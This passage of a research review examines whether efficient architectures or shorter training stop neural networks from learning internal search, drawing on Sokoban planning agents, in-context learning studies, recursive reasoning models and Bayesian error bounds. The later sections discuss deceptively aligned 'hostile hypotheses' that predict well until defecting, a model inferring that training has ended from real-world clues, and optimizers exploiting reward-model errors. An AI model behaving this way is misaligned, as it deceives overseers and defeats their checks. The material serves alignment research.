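| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

After 100 million steps, the DRC network showed most of the planning effect but solved fewer than half of the medium levels. Much of the later training improved its planning or the heuristics that guide its plans.

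A defender of Premise 2 could reply that "early" is relative. Episodes in this setup last at most 120 steps, so 70 million steps are at least 580,000 attempts at a level. A person learns to plan in Sokoban after far fewer attempts. If a new architecture needed only 10,000 attempts to play well, its training would end long before the point at which the DRC network began to plan. But the new architecture might also begin to plan sooner, since changes that made a network learn faster in the grokking experiments also made the general algorithm appear sooner.

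### Planning in other networks

The DRC network suits Sokoban unusually well because its memory has the same layout as the board and its ticks give it a ready-made loop. If only this design learned to plan, the results would be weak evidence about other learners. Bush and colleagues therefore tested a version with nine layers and one tick per move, which is closer to an ordinary recurrent network. After 100 million transitions, it solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and thinking steps let it solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels. The same probes and interventions indicated that it planned.

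Preliminary evidence suggests that feedforward networks can also plan. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. Their probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network plans the boxes' movements before the agent's. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the plan was complete by the tenth block, but in the other two it was still wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe on their own ResNet predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy.

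The main objection to the claim that search is a compact solution was that a feedforward network has to store a loop's computation separately for each pass. These results suggest that gradient descent can learn several passes anyway, at least when each one is as simple as extending a path by a square. Neither group reports when during training the ResNets began to plan.

Outside puzzles, the evidence is mostly about behaviour. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied recurrent agents that forage in a more naturalistic simulated world. The agents had no explicit world model, but they returned to places they had visited and explored where they were uncertain. Their abilities emerged in stages. Agents that plan typically revisit and explore in this way, but good heuristics could produce the same behaviour.

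### Learning algorithms inside a model

Suppose a model's input lists the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, followed by 3 and a blank. If the model fills in 6, it has learned a rule from the examples without any change to its weights, so its ordinary computation must include some procedure for learning from examples.

The simplest such procedure uses an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor", the head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Ms". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports that these heads form abruptly and early in language model training, at the same time as the models become much better at using their context. An induction head copies without comparing options, so it is a heuristic, though a very general one.

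Other procedures come closer to optimization. Take examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a rule y = w·x, and start with the guess w = 0. One step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors, with step size η, gives a new w and with it a prediction for a new input x:

$$w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = w_1 \cdot x = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The prediction is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new input. A simplified attention layer can compute this sum, so one layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, and further layers can carry out more. With the pairs above and η = 0.1, the prediction for 3 is 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three, and it approaches 6 with more steps.

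Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers trained on regression problems do something like this and are therefore learned optimizers whose objective is the regression loss. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in a similar way. Taufeeque and colleagues object that in-context regression is not agentic behaviour. The procedure reduces an error, but it does not choose actions or predict their consequences. In-context learning is therefore better evidence about when training produces general algorithms than about when it produces planners.

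### Memorized tasks and general methods

A model that has memorised its training tasks can also answer without a general method, by recognising from its input which task it faces. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared this strategy with a general method in three settings. In the simplest, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The model sees a series of draws from one urn and has to predict the next.

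The memorizing strategy, M, considers only the urns from training. It works out how probable each urn w is given the draws so far, and averages their predictions:

$$M(\text{next} \mid \text{draws}) = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{training urns}} p(w \mid \text{draws})\; p(\text{next} \mid w)$$

The generalizing strategy, G, allows for every possible mix. If all mixes are equally likely beforehand and there are m colours, it reduces to counting:

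$$G(\text{next is red} \mid \text{draws}) = \frac{\text{number of red draws} + 1}{\text{number of draws} + m}$$

Suppose training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%, and a new urn then produces 60 red balls in 100 draws. The memorizing strategy assigns almost all probability to the 80% urn, so it predicts red with probability 0.8. The generalizing strategy predicts red with probability 61/102, or about 0.6. On the training urns, however, memorizing does better, because a few draws can identify the urn, and with it the exact mix.

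Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers in three settings, varying the number of tasks and the length of training. For a given amount of training, models with few tasks memorized them, and models with many tasks used a general method. In all three settings, the models' outputs were close to one of these two strategies over most of the range. This fits the gambling experiments of Lange and Sprekeler and the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which task variety favours search over stored responses.

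*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports similar regimes for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Some strategies use only how often each symbol occurs, and others use which symbol follows which. With few training tasks, the network briefly recognised tasks by symbol frequencies, then settled on the better memorizing strategy. The loss levelled off near the value for each strategy before falling again, so the algorithms appeared in distinct stages rather than gradually.

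### When longer training removes the algorithm

Wurgaft and colleagues found that with a medium number of tasks, the result depended on training time. A model started close to the general method and later switched to memorizing. Longer training therefore left it with less of a learning algorithm, the opposite of what Premise 2 predicts.

Researchers call this fading "transience". They detect it by testing a model throughout training on inputs that it can answer only by using the examples provided. *Softmax ≥ Linear* points out that in-context learning can fade only if the model is able to memorize instead. In that paper's original setup, every input had its own labelling rule, so training involved about 410 million rules, far too many to store.

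*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) tracked how a small network's strategy changed during training. The network could either copy a label from the examples in its input or recall it from training. Copying dominated early on. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, copying coexisted with a hybrid strategy, in which the network took only the list of possible labels from the input and recalled from its weights which one was right. After that, the hybrid became dominant.

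Fading looks like grokking in reverse, and the difference comes from the training loss. In modular addition, memorizing and generalizing both fit the training data perfectly, so weight decay can favour the general circuit. In the urn task, memorizing achieves a lower training loss, so training favours switching to it. This leaves the question of why the general method comes first.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by the same kind of trade-off between fit and simplicity as in the formula by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, with the general method as the simpler solution. More tasks make memorizing more complex and delay the switch, and doubling the tasks more than doubles the training before it. With three fitted parameters and no access to the weights, this account predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including in conditions not used for fitting.

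*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes instead that the general method is an unfinished version of the memorizing one. The first few terms of a polynomial can approximate the broad shape of a complicated curve while missing its details. On this account, a partly trained model has learned the equivalent of the first few terms of the memorizing solution, which happen to be close to the general solution. If so, the model never built a separate learning algorithm that it later discarded. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes other proposals, including that in-context learning is at first more accurate for rare classes but loses this advantage once the model has seen enough examples of them.

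In-context learning can appear early or late in training, depending on the task. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found that when a model classified handwritten characters under stable conditions, in-context learning came first and then faded. A model trained to fit sine curves relied on its weights at first and developed a strong preference for in-context learning only late in training, which the paper compares to grokking. To avoid ending up with a learned learning algorithm, a developer would have to train longer on the first task and stop sooner on the second.

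### Language models

There is much less evidence on when language models begin to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) cite studies that found signs of future words or moves inside language models writing poetry or solving simple block-stacking puzzles. These studies examined trained models, so they do not show when the ability formed. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize for a goal.

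*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes research that divides reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks into two stages. The ability to reflect on a problem appears suddenly, as the model masters the "planning tokens" that organise its written reasoning. This looks like a threshold within reinforcement learning, although the survey says the finer details of these stages remain largely unexplored. It also reports that in the first stage, the model overwhelmingly samples tokens it has already explored instead of the best ones, so some of the sudden gain may come from combining abilities that pretraining had already provided.

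### What less training would have prevented

The Sokoban agent learned to plan early in training, so shortening the run would have been a poor way to prevent planning while preserving skill. Cutting the two-billion-step run by 95% would have left most of the planning effect in place and reduced the solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 47.9%. To avoid planning altogether, a developer would have had to stop within the first few tens of millions of steps, when the agent was even weaker.

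Whether a model learns a general method for in-context learning depends on the variety of its training tasks. Longer training can then either build that method or replace it with memorized tasks, so in-context learning doesn't always appear at the same stage of training. Reducing the variety would prevent the general method more reliably than stopping early, but the model would then fail on new tasks, which developers usually want it to handle.

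The most direct test of Premise 2 would compare a fast and a slow learner of equal skill, but neither body of evidence includes this comparison. The Sokoban networks would allow it, because the DRC network solved 95.4% of ordinary levels after 100 million steps and the ResNet reached the same rate after a billion. If less training gives planning less chance to form, the ResNet after a billion steps should rely more on internal plans than the DRC network after 100 million. Researchers could check this by training probes on both networks and measuring how often changing the plan changes the agent's moves.

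## Efficient architectures that build search in

The DRC network learned to play Sokoban with much less training than the ResNet, so it is a good example of a better inductive bias. It also plans, using the same memory and repeated ticks that seem to make it learn quickly. If other architectures are efficient at reasoning tasks for similar reasons, Premise 3 fails on the tasks where search matters most. Designers wrote a search algorithm into some of these architectures, while others only make search easier to learn.

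### Planners that designers write

AlphaZero, like Leela, uses a Monte Carlo tree search that programmers wrote by hand. For any position, its network supplies a prior probability P(a) for each move a and an estimate of who will win. The search follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches one it has not evaluated. The network then evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update the average value Q(a) of each move that led there. In its basic form, the rule for choosing which move to follow is

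$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n(a)}$$

where n(a) is the number of times the search has tried move a, n is the total for all moves, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A 20 times and move B five times. A has a prior of 0.8 and an average value of 0.5, while B has 0.2 and 0.6. Their scores are 0.69 and 0.77, so the search tries B next, although the network's prior favoured A. At the end, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

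The search also produces the training data. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, Leela plays games against itself using the search. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities to match the share of visits each move received, and its value estimates to match the results of the games. A better network strengthens the search, which then provides better training targets.

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which keeps the search but learns a substitute for the rules. It turns its observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers, and predicts how each action would change that state. The search runs through these predicted states, which don't have to match real board positions as long as they support good predictions. MuZero was superhuman at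 chess, shogi and Go, and it beat the previous best results on Atari video games.

Search accounts for only part of this efficiency. *Procedural generalization by planning with self-supervised world models* (2021) traces MuZero's ability to handle new levels to planning, varied training data and an extra training signal that improves its internal representations. Other experiments, which weakened or removed MuZero's planning, suggest that it helps mostly during training, by providing better targets and more useful data. Shallow searches usually worked as well as more complex ones, except on the hardest reasoning tasks.

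### Networks that make iteration cheap

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tests whether designers need to build a planner into a network. It compares the DRC network with other general-purpose networks and with networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm. A value iteration network (VIN) repeatedly passes estimates of value between neighbouring squares. ATreeC builds a small search tree from learned states, and I2A simulates possible futures with a learned model and uses them to choose an action. The table gives the share of unseen Sokoban levels that each network solved.

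| Network | Built-in planning structure | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 14% | 96% |
| Convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| LSTM without a board layout | None | 5% | 74% |
| I2A | Simulated futures | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Value iteration | 12% | 56% |

In Sokoban, the DRC network learned fastest and finished highest, while all three networks with built-in planning structure finished below the plain convolutional network. But a built-in planner can be the most efficient choice when it suits the task. In a simple navigation task on a 32-by-32 grid, the VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC network and 3% for a convolutional network. By ten million steps, the DRC network had reached 99% and the VIN 97%. The VIN's structure closely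 matches the problem of walking around fixed obstacles, but some obstacles in Sokoban are boxes that the player moves.

The LSTM's results show that recurrence alone is not enough. The DRC network also has a memory laid out like the board. When Guez and colleagues replaced its three layers and three ticks with nine layers and one tick, the network learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final score. It eventually solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5% for the original. Reusing layers therefore mainly reduced the training needed and did not improve final performance.

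The DRC network also generalized well from limited data. When it was trained on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, performance fell by 3.5% for the standard version and 18.5% for the smaller one. An earlier study reported a 34% drop for I2A in the same test.

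Guez and colleagues did not test MuZero, but Bush and colleagues, citing later work, report that DRC agents outperform it at Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues say only that DRC agents rival it. By either account, the DRC network's learned planning was competitive with a hand-written search. A hand-written search can still help on the hardest levels. The nine-layer network solved 80% of these in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% but took ten hours.

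In the earlier toy model's terms, the DRC design reduces f(x), the training required to learn search. Its designers provided the loop and memory that a planner needs, but they didn't write a planner.

### Small recursive models

Other small networks use similar loops to output the whole solution to a puzzle. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced one such network, HRM, and tested it on very hard Sudokus, on finding the best path through 30-by-30 mazes, and on ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of grids. HRM has 27 million parameters and two modules that update at different rates. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), whose best versions have five to seven million parameters. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the TRM paper won the contest's first-place paper award.

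TRM keeps the puzzle x, a current answer y and a working state z, and uses one two-layer network for every update:

1. The network updates z six times, using x, y and z.
2. It updates y once, using y and z.
3. It carries out steps 1 and 2 three times in all.
4. Training compares y with the correct solution and adjusts the weights. The next round starts from the current y and z, for up to 16 rounds.

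Each round applies 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers of computation, so 16 rounds apply 672 layers, although the network stores only two.

TRM solved 87.4% of new Sudokus after training on about 1,000. A network with 27 million parameters that answered in one pass solved none. On mazes, a version of TRM with attention solved 85.3%, and the one-pass network again solved none. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled TRM's layers and halved the number of updates of z, keeping the total depth about the same, its Sudoku score fell to 79.5%, apparently because the larger network overfitted the small dataset.

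In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained these models with matched data and added a control without recursion. They also developed a more stable recursive model with 13.6 million parameters. In one of their tasks, the network is given a list of numbers and a result, and has to recover the missing arithmetic operators from up to 16,384 combinations. The results ranged from 0 to 101 in training, and the table includes a test with results from 102 to 201.

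| Model | Sudoku | Maze | Arithmetic, familiar range | Arithmetic, larger results | ARC-AGI-1, two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control without recursion | 18.3% | 8.0% | 78.5% | 7.5% | 33.5% |
| HRM | 50.0% | 71.1% | 92.0% | 13.8% | 40.3% |
| TRM | 87.4% | 80.0% | 98.8% | 36.2% | 44.6% |
| New recursive model | 98.4% | 84.7% | 96.3% | 71.2% | 59.5% |

The control did fairly well on familiar arithmetic but failed when the results were larger, as one would expect from a network that relies on patterns specific to its training range. But recursion does not guarantee a more general method. The researchers trained another version of the new model with the same architecture and computation, changing only which recursive steps the gradient passed through. This version scored 99.6% on familiar arithmetic but only 17.9% when the results were larger.

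The loop matters more than how designers divide its state. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced TRM's two states with one that every step updates in the same way. With the same data, parameters and computation, the new design matched TRM on mazes and beat it by 3.8 percentage points on Sudoku. An earlier single-state version by Jolicoeur-Martineau scored well below the standard TRM, so the details of the update still matter.

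These models need few examples but many training updates. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on 1,000 shuffled versions of each Sudoku puzzle for 60,000 epochs. If long training allows search to form, using only 1,000 original puzzles does not make it less likely.

The parameter counts can also mislead. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) reports that TRM's ARC version uses a separate table of 50,911 entries that give the network information about particular puzzles. At 512 numbers per entry, the table holds about 26 million numbers, compared with seven million parameters in the network. TRM also answers up to 1,000 altered copies of each ARC puzzle and takes a vote among the answers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that the original paper did not fully measure how much the voting contributes.

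### What the recursive models compute

A network that revises its answer many times could be comparing options, or it could be applying a rule that improves any answer a little. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) examined HRM's internal states as it worked on Sudokus. Averaged over many puzzles, its error fell smoothly from pass to pass. On a single puzzle, the error usually fell to a plateau and stayed there for many passes. It then dropped suddenly to zero on some puzzles and never reached zero on others.

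The plateaus occur near false fixed points, which are states that the network keeps returning to although they give a wrong answer. Ren and Liu compared these states with a count of how often a completed grid ŷ breaks the rules:

$$E(\hat{y}) = \sum_{\text{rows, columns, boxes}} \; \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(\text{count of } d - 1,\; 0)$$

A row with three 5s, for example, adds 2 to the count. In the case Ren and Liu illustrate, the count rose slightly on the way from the false fixed point to the true one and then fell to zero. The false fixed point was therefore a shallow local minimum, where an optimizer that only accepts improvements gets stuck. Ren and Liu suggest that HRM may be implicitly minimizing something like this count, but consider it premature to say that HRM runs an optimization algorithm.

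If HRM did minimize the count, it would have a learned objective that differs from its training objective. Training compares the output with the correct solution, which the network doesn't have when it solves a new puzzle. The count is zero for any legal grid, even one that changes the puzzle's given digits. HRM's architecture does not prevent it from overwriting those digits.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. They gave it more guesses by relabelling the digits and by combining copies of the model saved at different points in training. They also added some easier puzzles to its training data. Together, these changes raised its Sudoku score from 55.0% to 96.9%.

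*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) instead describes HRM as gradually refining a solution while taking the constraints into account. Setting its high-level state to zero lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 6.8 percentage points at the first step and 26.0 at the last. Moving a later state to an earlier step slightly improved the answers. These results are averages over many puzzles, so they are compatible with the sudden jumps Ren and Liu saw in individual puzzles.

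According to both papers, HRM's performance does not come from its division into two modules. Rodrigues and Kang found that a recurrent transformer with a single state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM, while a transformer that answered in one pass got more than 30 cells wrong on average.

Rodrigues and Kang could also use probes to detect, with roughly 90% accuracy, whether HRM's current answer broke the rules of Sudoku. But removing the directions those probes used did no more damage than removing random ones, so it is unclear whether HRM uses this information to revise its answers. HRM also seems to revise one candidate solution instead of comparing several, which makes it a weaker case of internal search than the Sokoban agent.

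Once a recursive model has solved a puzzle, its state tends to settle. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) reports that a model with attention absorbed even the disturbances most likely to grow within 16 steps, whereas similar disturbances persisted in a model without attention. An iterative solver should settle at a solution, but many processes that don't optimize anything also settle.

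### Layers that solve a small optimization problem

Designers have also built optimization into the layers that language models use to read text. In the test-time-training layers that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, the memory is itself a small model with weights W. Each token supplies a key k and a value v, and the layer takes a gradient step that makes W better at predicting v from k:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(Wk - v)\,k^\top$$

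In the simplest version, the layer uses its memory by multiplying W by a query q. Another version uses a small neural network as the memory.

MesaNet, which von Oswald and colleagues presented in 2025, solves the problem fully instead of taking one step per token. Leaving out a mechanism for forgetting old tokens, its memory after t tokens is

$$W_t = \arg\min_W \; \frac12 \sum_{i \le t} \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$$

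where λ sets a penalty on large weights. In the earlier example with the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, one gradient step with η = 0.1 predicted 3 for a new input of 3. With λ = 0.1, the full solution is w = 10/5.1, which predicts 5.9, close to the correct answer of 6.

Both designs performed well as language models. At sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, networks with test-time-training layers matched or beat a transformer and Mamba, a modern recurrent network. They continued to benefit from more context beyond 16,000 tokens, where Mamba stopped improving. MesaNet predicted text better than earlier recurrent networks, particularly when the task required a long context, but it used more computation.

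These layers could replace one kind of learned optimizer. An ordinary transformer can learn during training to do gradient descent on the examples in its input, but here the designers write that procedure into the layer. They also choose the loss, although training still determines the keys and values, and so what the layer learns to predict. But the layers only fit a memory to the text and don't compare actions. Other parts of the network could use the better memory to plan, and measuring how well the network predicts text wouldn't reveal this.

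### Does built-in search make learned search unnecessary?

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that hard-coded optimization might reduce the risk of learned optimizers. The network would supply only an objective, and designers would write the search that optimizes it. The stronger the built-in search, the less the network would gain from learning its own.

Their own toy model gives this suggestion limited support. In that model, built-in search has the same effect as any other bias that supplies skill directly, so learned search declines only once there are no heuristics left to replace.

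Leela is the best available test, since its developers train its network on the results of a search and normally run it inside one. Jenner and colleagues found that the network still learned to look ahead, and Cruz found signs that it considers more than one line of play. Built-in search therefore does not prevent learned look-ahead. The search may encourage it, because the network has to predict which moves the search will visit most, which often depends on what happens several moves later. However, the network might have learned more look-ahead without the outer search. To find out, researchers could train identical networks with and without a search and compare their look-ahead at equal playing strength.

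The outer search can also correct the network. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the "forgotten" puzzles, where the network picks the winning move in an intermediate layer but a different move in the final layer. With enough search, the engine recovered the winning moves. It needed less search when it used the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer, so the final layer's bias toward safe play still made the engine search more.

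Some alignment researchers think designers should deliberately build search in if this does not reduce performance, because people can understand and control an optimizer they wrote. In AlphaZero, for example, developers can see which lines the search visits and limit how many it explores. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) likewise predicts that the plans of explicit planners such as MuZero will reveal more about the planners' future actions than a DRC agent's hidden activations will reveal about its own, because people can usually read those plans.

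This transparency covers the search procedure but not everything the search relies on. AlphaZero ranks moves using a learned estimate of who will win. In chess, the result of the game eventually shows whether that estimate was right. Many real tasks have no such check, and in those a strong search might find plans that score well only because the estimate is wrong. MuZero's predicted states are also learned, so a developer can list the actions in a plan without knowing what the network predicts they will lead to. Thinker, another agent in the 2024 paper, learns how to use its learned model, so part of its search procedure is learned too.

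Advocates of built-in search also note that if optimizing at run time makes systems more competitive, engineers should increasingly build it in. If they do, that would be evidence that general-purpose networks could also benefit from learning to search. The Sokoban results support this too, since the network that learned fastest was one that learned to plan on its own.

The designs therefore affect Premise 3 differently. AlphaZero and MuZero take over some of the search, and layers like MesaNet's take over a narrower kind of optimization, but neither approach rules out learned search in the rest of the network. The DRC network makes search easier to learn, and HRM and TRM probably do too, because they provide efficient iteration and training determines how it is used.

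## Whether less training leaves a learned optimizer with better or worse goals

The DRC network learned Sokoban quickly and still learned to plan, so a better bias can reduce training without removing internal search. The objective of that search then matters, and training on fewer examples could make it better or worse. A learner with a good bias needs less evidence to find the right objective, but shorter training also provides less of that evidence.

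### A limit on mistakes

The strongest formal case for better biases comes from Bayesian prediction. A Bayesian predictor keeps a large set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to each possible next outcome. Every hypothesis starts with a prior weight, and the predictor's forecast is the weighted average of these probabilities. After each outcome, a hypothesis gains weight if it assigned that outcome a higher probability than the average did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one.

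Some of the hypotheses may be hostile, meaning that they describe an optimizer that predicts accurately while this helps it gain posterior weight, then makes a false prediction when that serves its own objective. Such a hypothesis is the Bayesian counterpart of a deceptively aligned model.

Suppose the true hypothesis has prior weight w. The probability that the predictor gives to any sequence of data is a sum over all the hypotheses, so it is at least w times the probability that the truth gives. Taking logarithms,

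$$-\ln P(\text{data}) \;\le\; -\ln P_{\text{true}}(\text{data}) + \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side is the predictor's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the loss it would have had if it had known the truth from the start. The excess is at most ln(1/w), however long the predictor runs. This bound is 69 nats (the unit of log loss for natural logarithms) with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and 14 nats with a weight of 2⁻²⁰.

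This limits the number of mistakes the predictor can make. If the true hypothesis gives every actual outcome a probability of 1, the predictor loses at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, each time it gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less. That can happen at most 100 times with the first prior and 20 times with the second, even with all the hostile hypotheses combined. The same logarithm appears in the Occam bound on how many examples a learner needs.

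The bound does not limit how bad each mistake is. A hostile hypothesis that waits for the right moment may need only one.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) proposes a way to catch such a mistake before it happens. The learner imitates a demonstrator, such as a human operator, in a world that never resets, so it cannot practise safely first. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator what to do.

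One way to do this is to take the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses gives to an action:

$$p(a) = \min_{h \,\in\, \text{leading}} p_h(a), \qquad p(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a p(a)$$

Suppose the choice is between braking and driving on. One leading hypothesis gives braking a probability of 0.9 and driving on 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator brakes with probability 0.2, drives on with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7. If both hypotheses gave 0.9 and 0.1, it would never ask.

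As long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely to choose a given action by itself than the demonstrator would be. A hostile hypothesis can match the true one for years, but when their predictions differ, the imitator asks the demonstrator, and the answer is evidence against the hostile hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter prove an upper limit on the probability, under the imitator, of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The imitator's questions also quickly become rare.

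With a better prior, fewer hypotheses can block an action, so this cautious imitator should have to ask less often. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with weight w. Its weight can fall for a while through bad luck, but the chance that it ever drops below w/100 is at most 1%, so a cutoff at w/100 keeps it in the leading group with a probability of at least 99%. Since the weights add up to at most one, no more than 100/w hypotheses can be above the cutoff. That limit is about 100 million when w is 2⁻²⁰ and about 10³² when w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. However, the designer does not know w and has to guess how good the prior is.

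### Where the guarantee stops

Few developers would train a system this way, and a learner without the veto depends on a different quantity. Before the hostile hypothesis makes its move, what matters is its weight relative to the truth's:

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{true} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{true})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{true})}$$

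As long as both hypotheses predict the data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value, however many examples the learner sees. Suppose a new architecture raises the truth's weight from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰ and the hostile hypothesis's from 2⁻⁹⁸ to 2⁻¹⁸. The new learner needs far less data, yet the hostile hypothesis is still four times as probable as the truth. This could easily happen, because a hostile optimizer also needs a good model of the world, and a bias that makes such models easier to learn helps both hypotheses.

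In an online discussion of the proposal, Hubinger objected that neural networks do not learn this way. The guarantee depends on keeping many hypotheses and tracking their weights, whereas gradient descent is a local search that ends with one network. Hubinger expects developers to keep using gradient descent because anything close to true Bayesian learning takes far too much computation. In Hubinger's view, then, the training process that removes the problem is less efficient than gradient descent. The learner with the error bound uses data efficiently but computation very inefficiently.

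Another participant saw no sharp line between the two kinds of learning, because any effective learner has to approximate Bayesian inference to some extent to learn from a reasonable amount of data. The participant suggested that developers might get several leading hypotheses by training the same network repeatedly from different random weights, and have the system ask for help when the copies disagree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and probably more so as they get larger. If the copies shared a mistake, they would not disagree about it, and the system would not ask for help.

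The same participant then suggested training a network to be cautious. It would practise on artificial worlds where the correct probabilities are known. It would get a small reward for an accurate prediction, nothing for asking, and a penalty for giving any outcome much more than its correct probability. In one version of the rule, an exact prediction earns 0.1, while giving a probability of 0.5 to something that happens 1% of the time loses about 44. Running the network in n such worlds, each for as long as its eventual job will last, would reduce the chance of a failure on the job to the order of 1/n.

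Hubinger's first doubt was that high scores on a reward do not show that the network's own search aims at that reward. His second was that a useful system has to read about the real world, where it could learn the date or whether anyone has factored a particular huge number, and infer that training is over. The reply was that the network would have no contact with the real world in training, and would detect no change if the real world looked like one more draw from the same collection. The argument ended with Hubinger doubting that this last condition is realistic. Even if it is, search could already form in the outer loop, because the proposal is a form of meta-learning.

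Theory built for Bayesian learners may also transfer badly to real networks because of their finite size and high dimension. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that singular learning theory is rigorous in its own regime, but that these properties limit its practical use. The same caution applies to the formula from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues.

### What fewer examples leave open

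The case against training on less data is that a learner may never see an example that distinguishes two objectives, such as the maze agent's "reach a door" and "reach something red". Suppose one training maze in 500 has a blue door. A learner that needs 10,000 mazes to navigate well will see about 20 blue doors. A learner with a better bias, which navigates equally well after 500 mazes, will see one on average and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

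Efficient learning is risky here because skill and goals depend on different parts of the data. The optimizer can learn navigation from every maze, but it can learn about doors only from the rare, unusual ones. A bias that helps it learn more skill from each ordinary maze lets the developer stop training sooner. Since the unusual mazes are no more common than before, the optimizer sees fewer of them.

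A developer with an efficient learner could still train on only 500 mazes and make sure that 20 have blue doors, but this works only if the developer has thought of blue doors.

The same gap appears when developers train a separate model to predict which outputs people prefer and use its scores as a reward. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* says that a low average error shows the reward model is accurate where training data are plentiful, but the system that maximizes its scores moves away from those cases. If the reward model is badly wrong in one situation in a thousand, its average error barely rises, but an optimizer can seek out that situation every time.

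Experiments on language models suggest that the content of the training data matters a great deal. *Selective Generalization* (2025) found a consistent trade-off between improving a model's capabilities and keeping it aligned, which mixing alignment examples into the training data was not enough to resolve. The paper builds on earlier work on "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model only on code with security holes could lead it to give wildly misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The insecure code was consistent with both a narrow lesson about code and a general disposition to do harm, so adding more of it would not have ruled out either one.

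In an older case, from 2023, Meta fine-tuned a language model called LIMA on a small set of selected examples, only 13 of which concerned safety. *MetaAI less is less for alignment*, a critique of that work, repeats Meta's figures that LIMA answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely but only six of the ten with malicious intent, which leaves 18 safe answers to the other 20. LIMA sometimes refused outright, such as when a prompt asked for a celebrity's address, and did worse when the bad intent was implicit. The 13 examples seem to have covered the obvious cases better than the disguised ones. But these figures come from a single model, and another hundred examples of obvious cases might have left the same gap.

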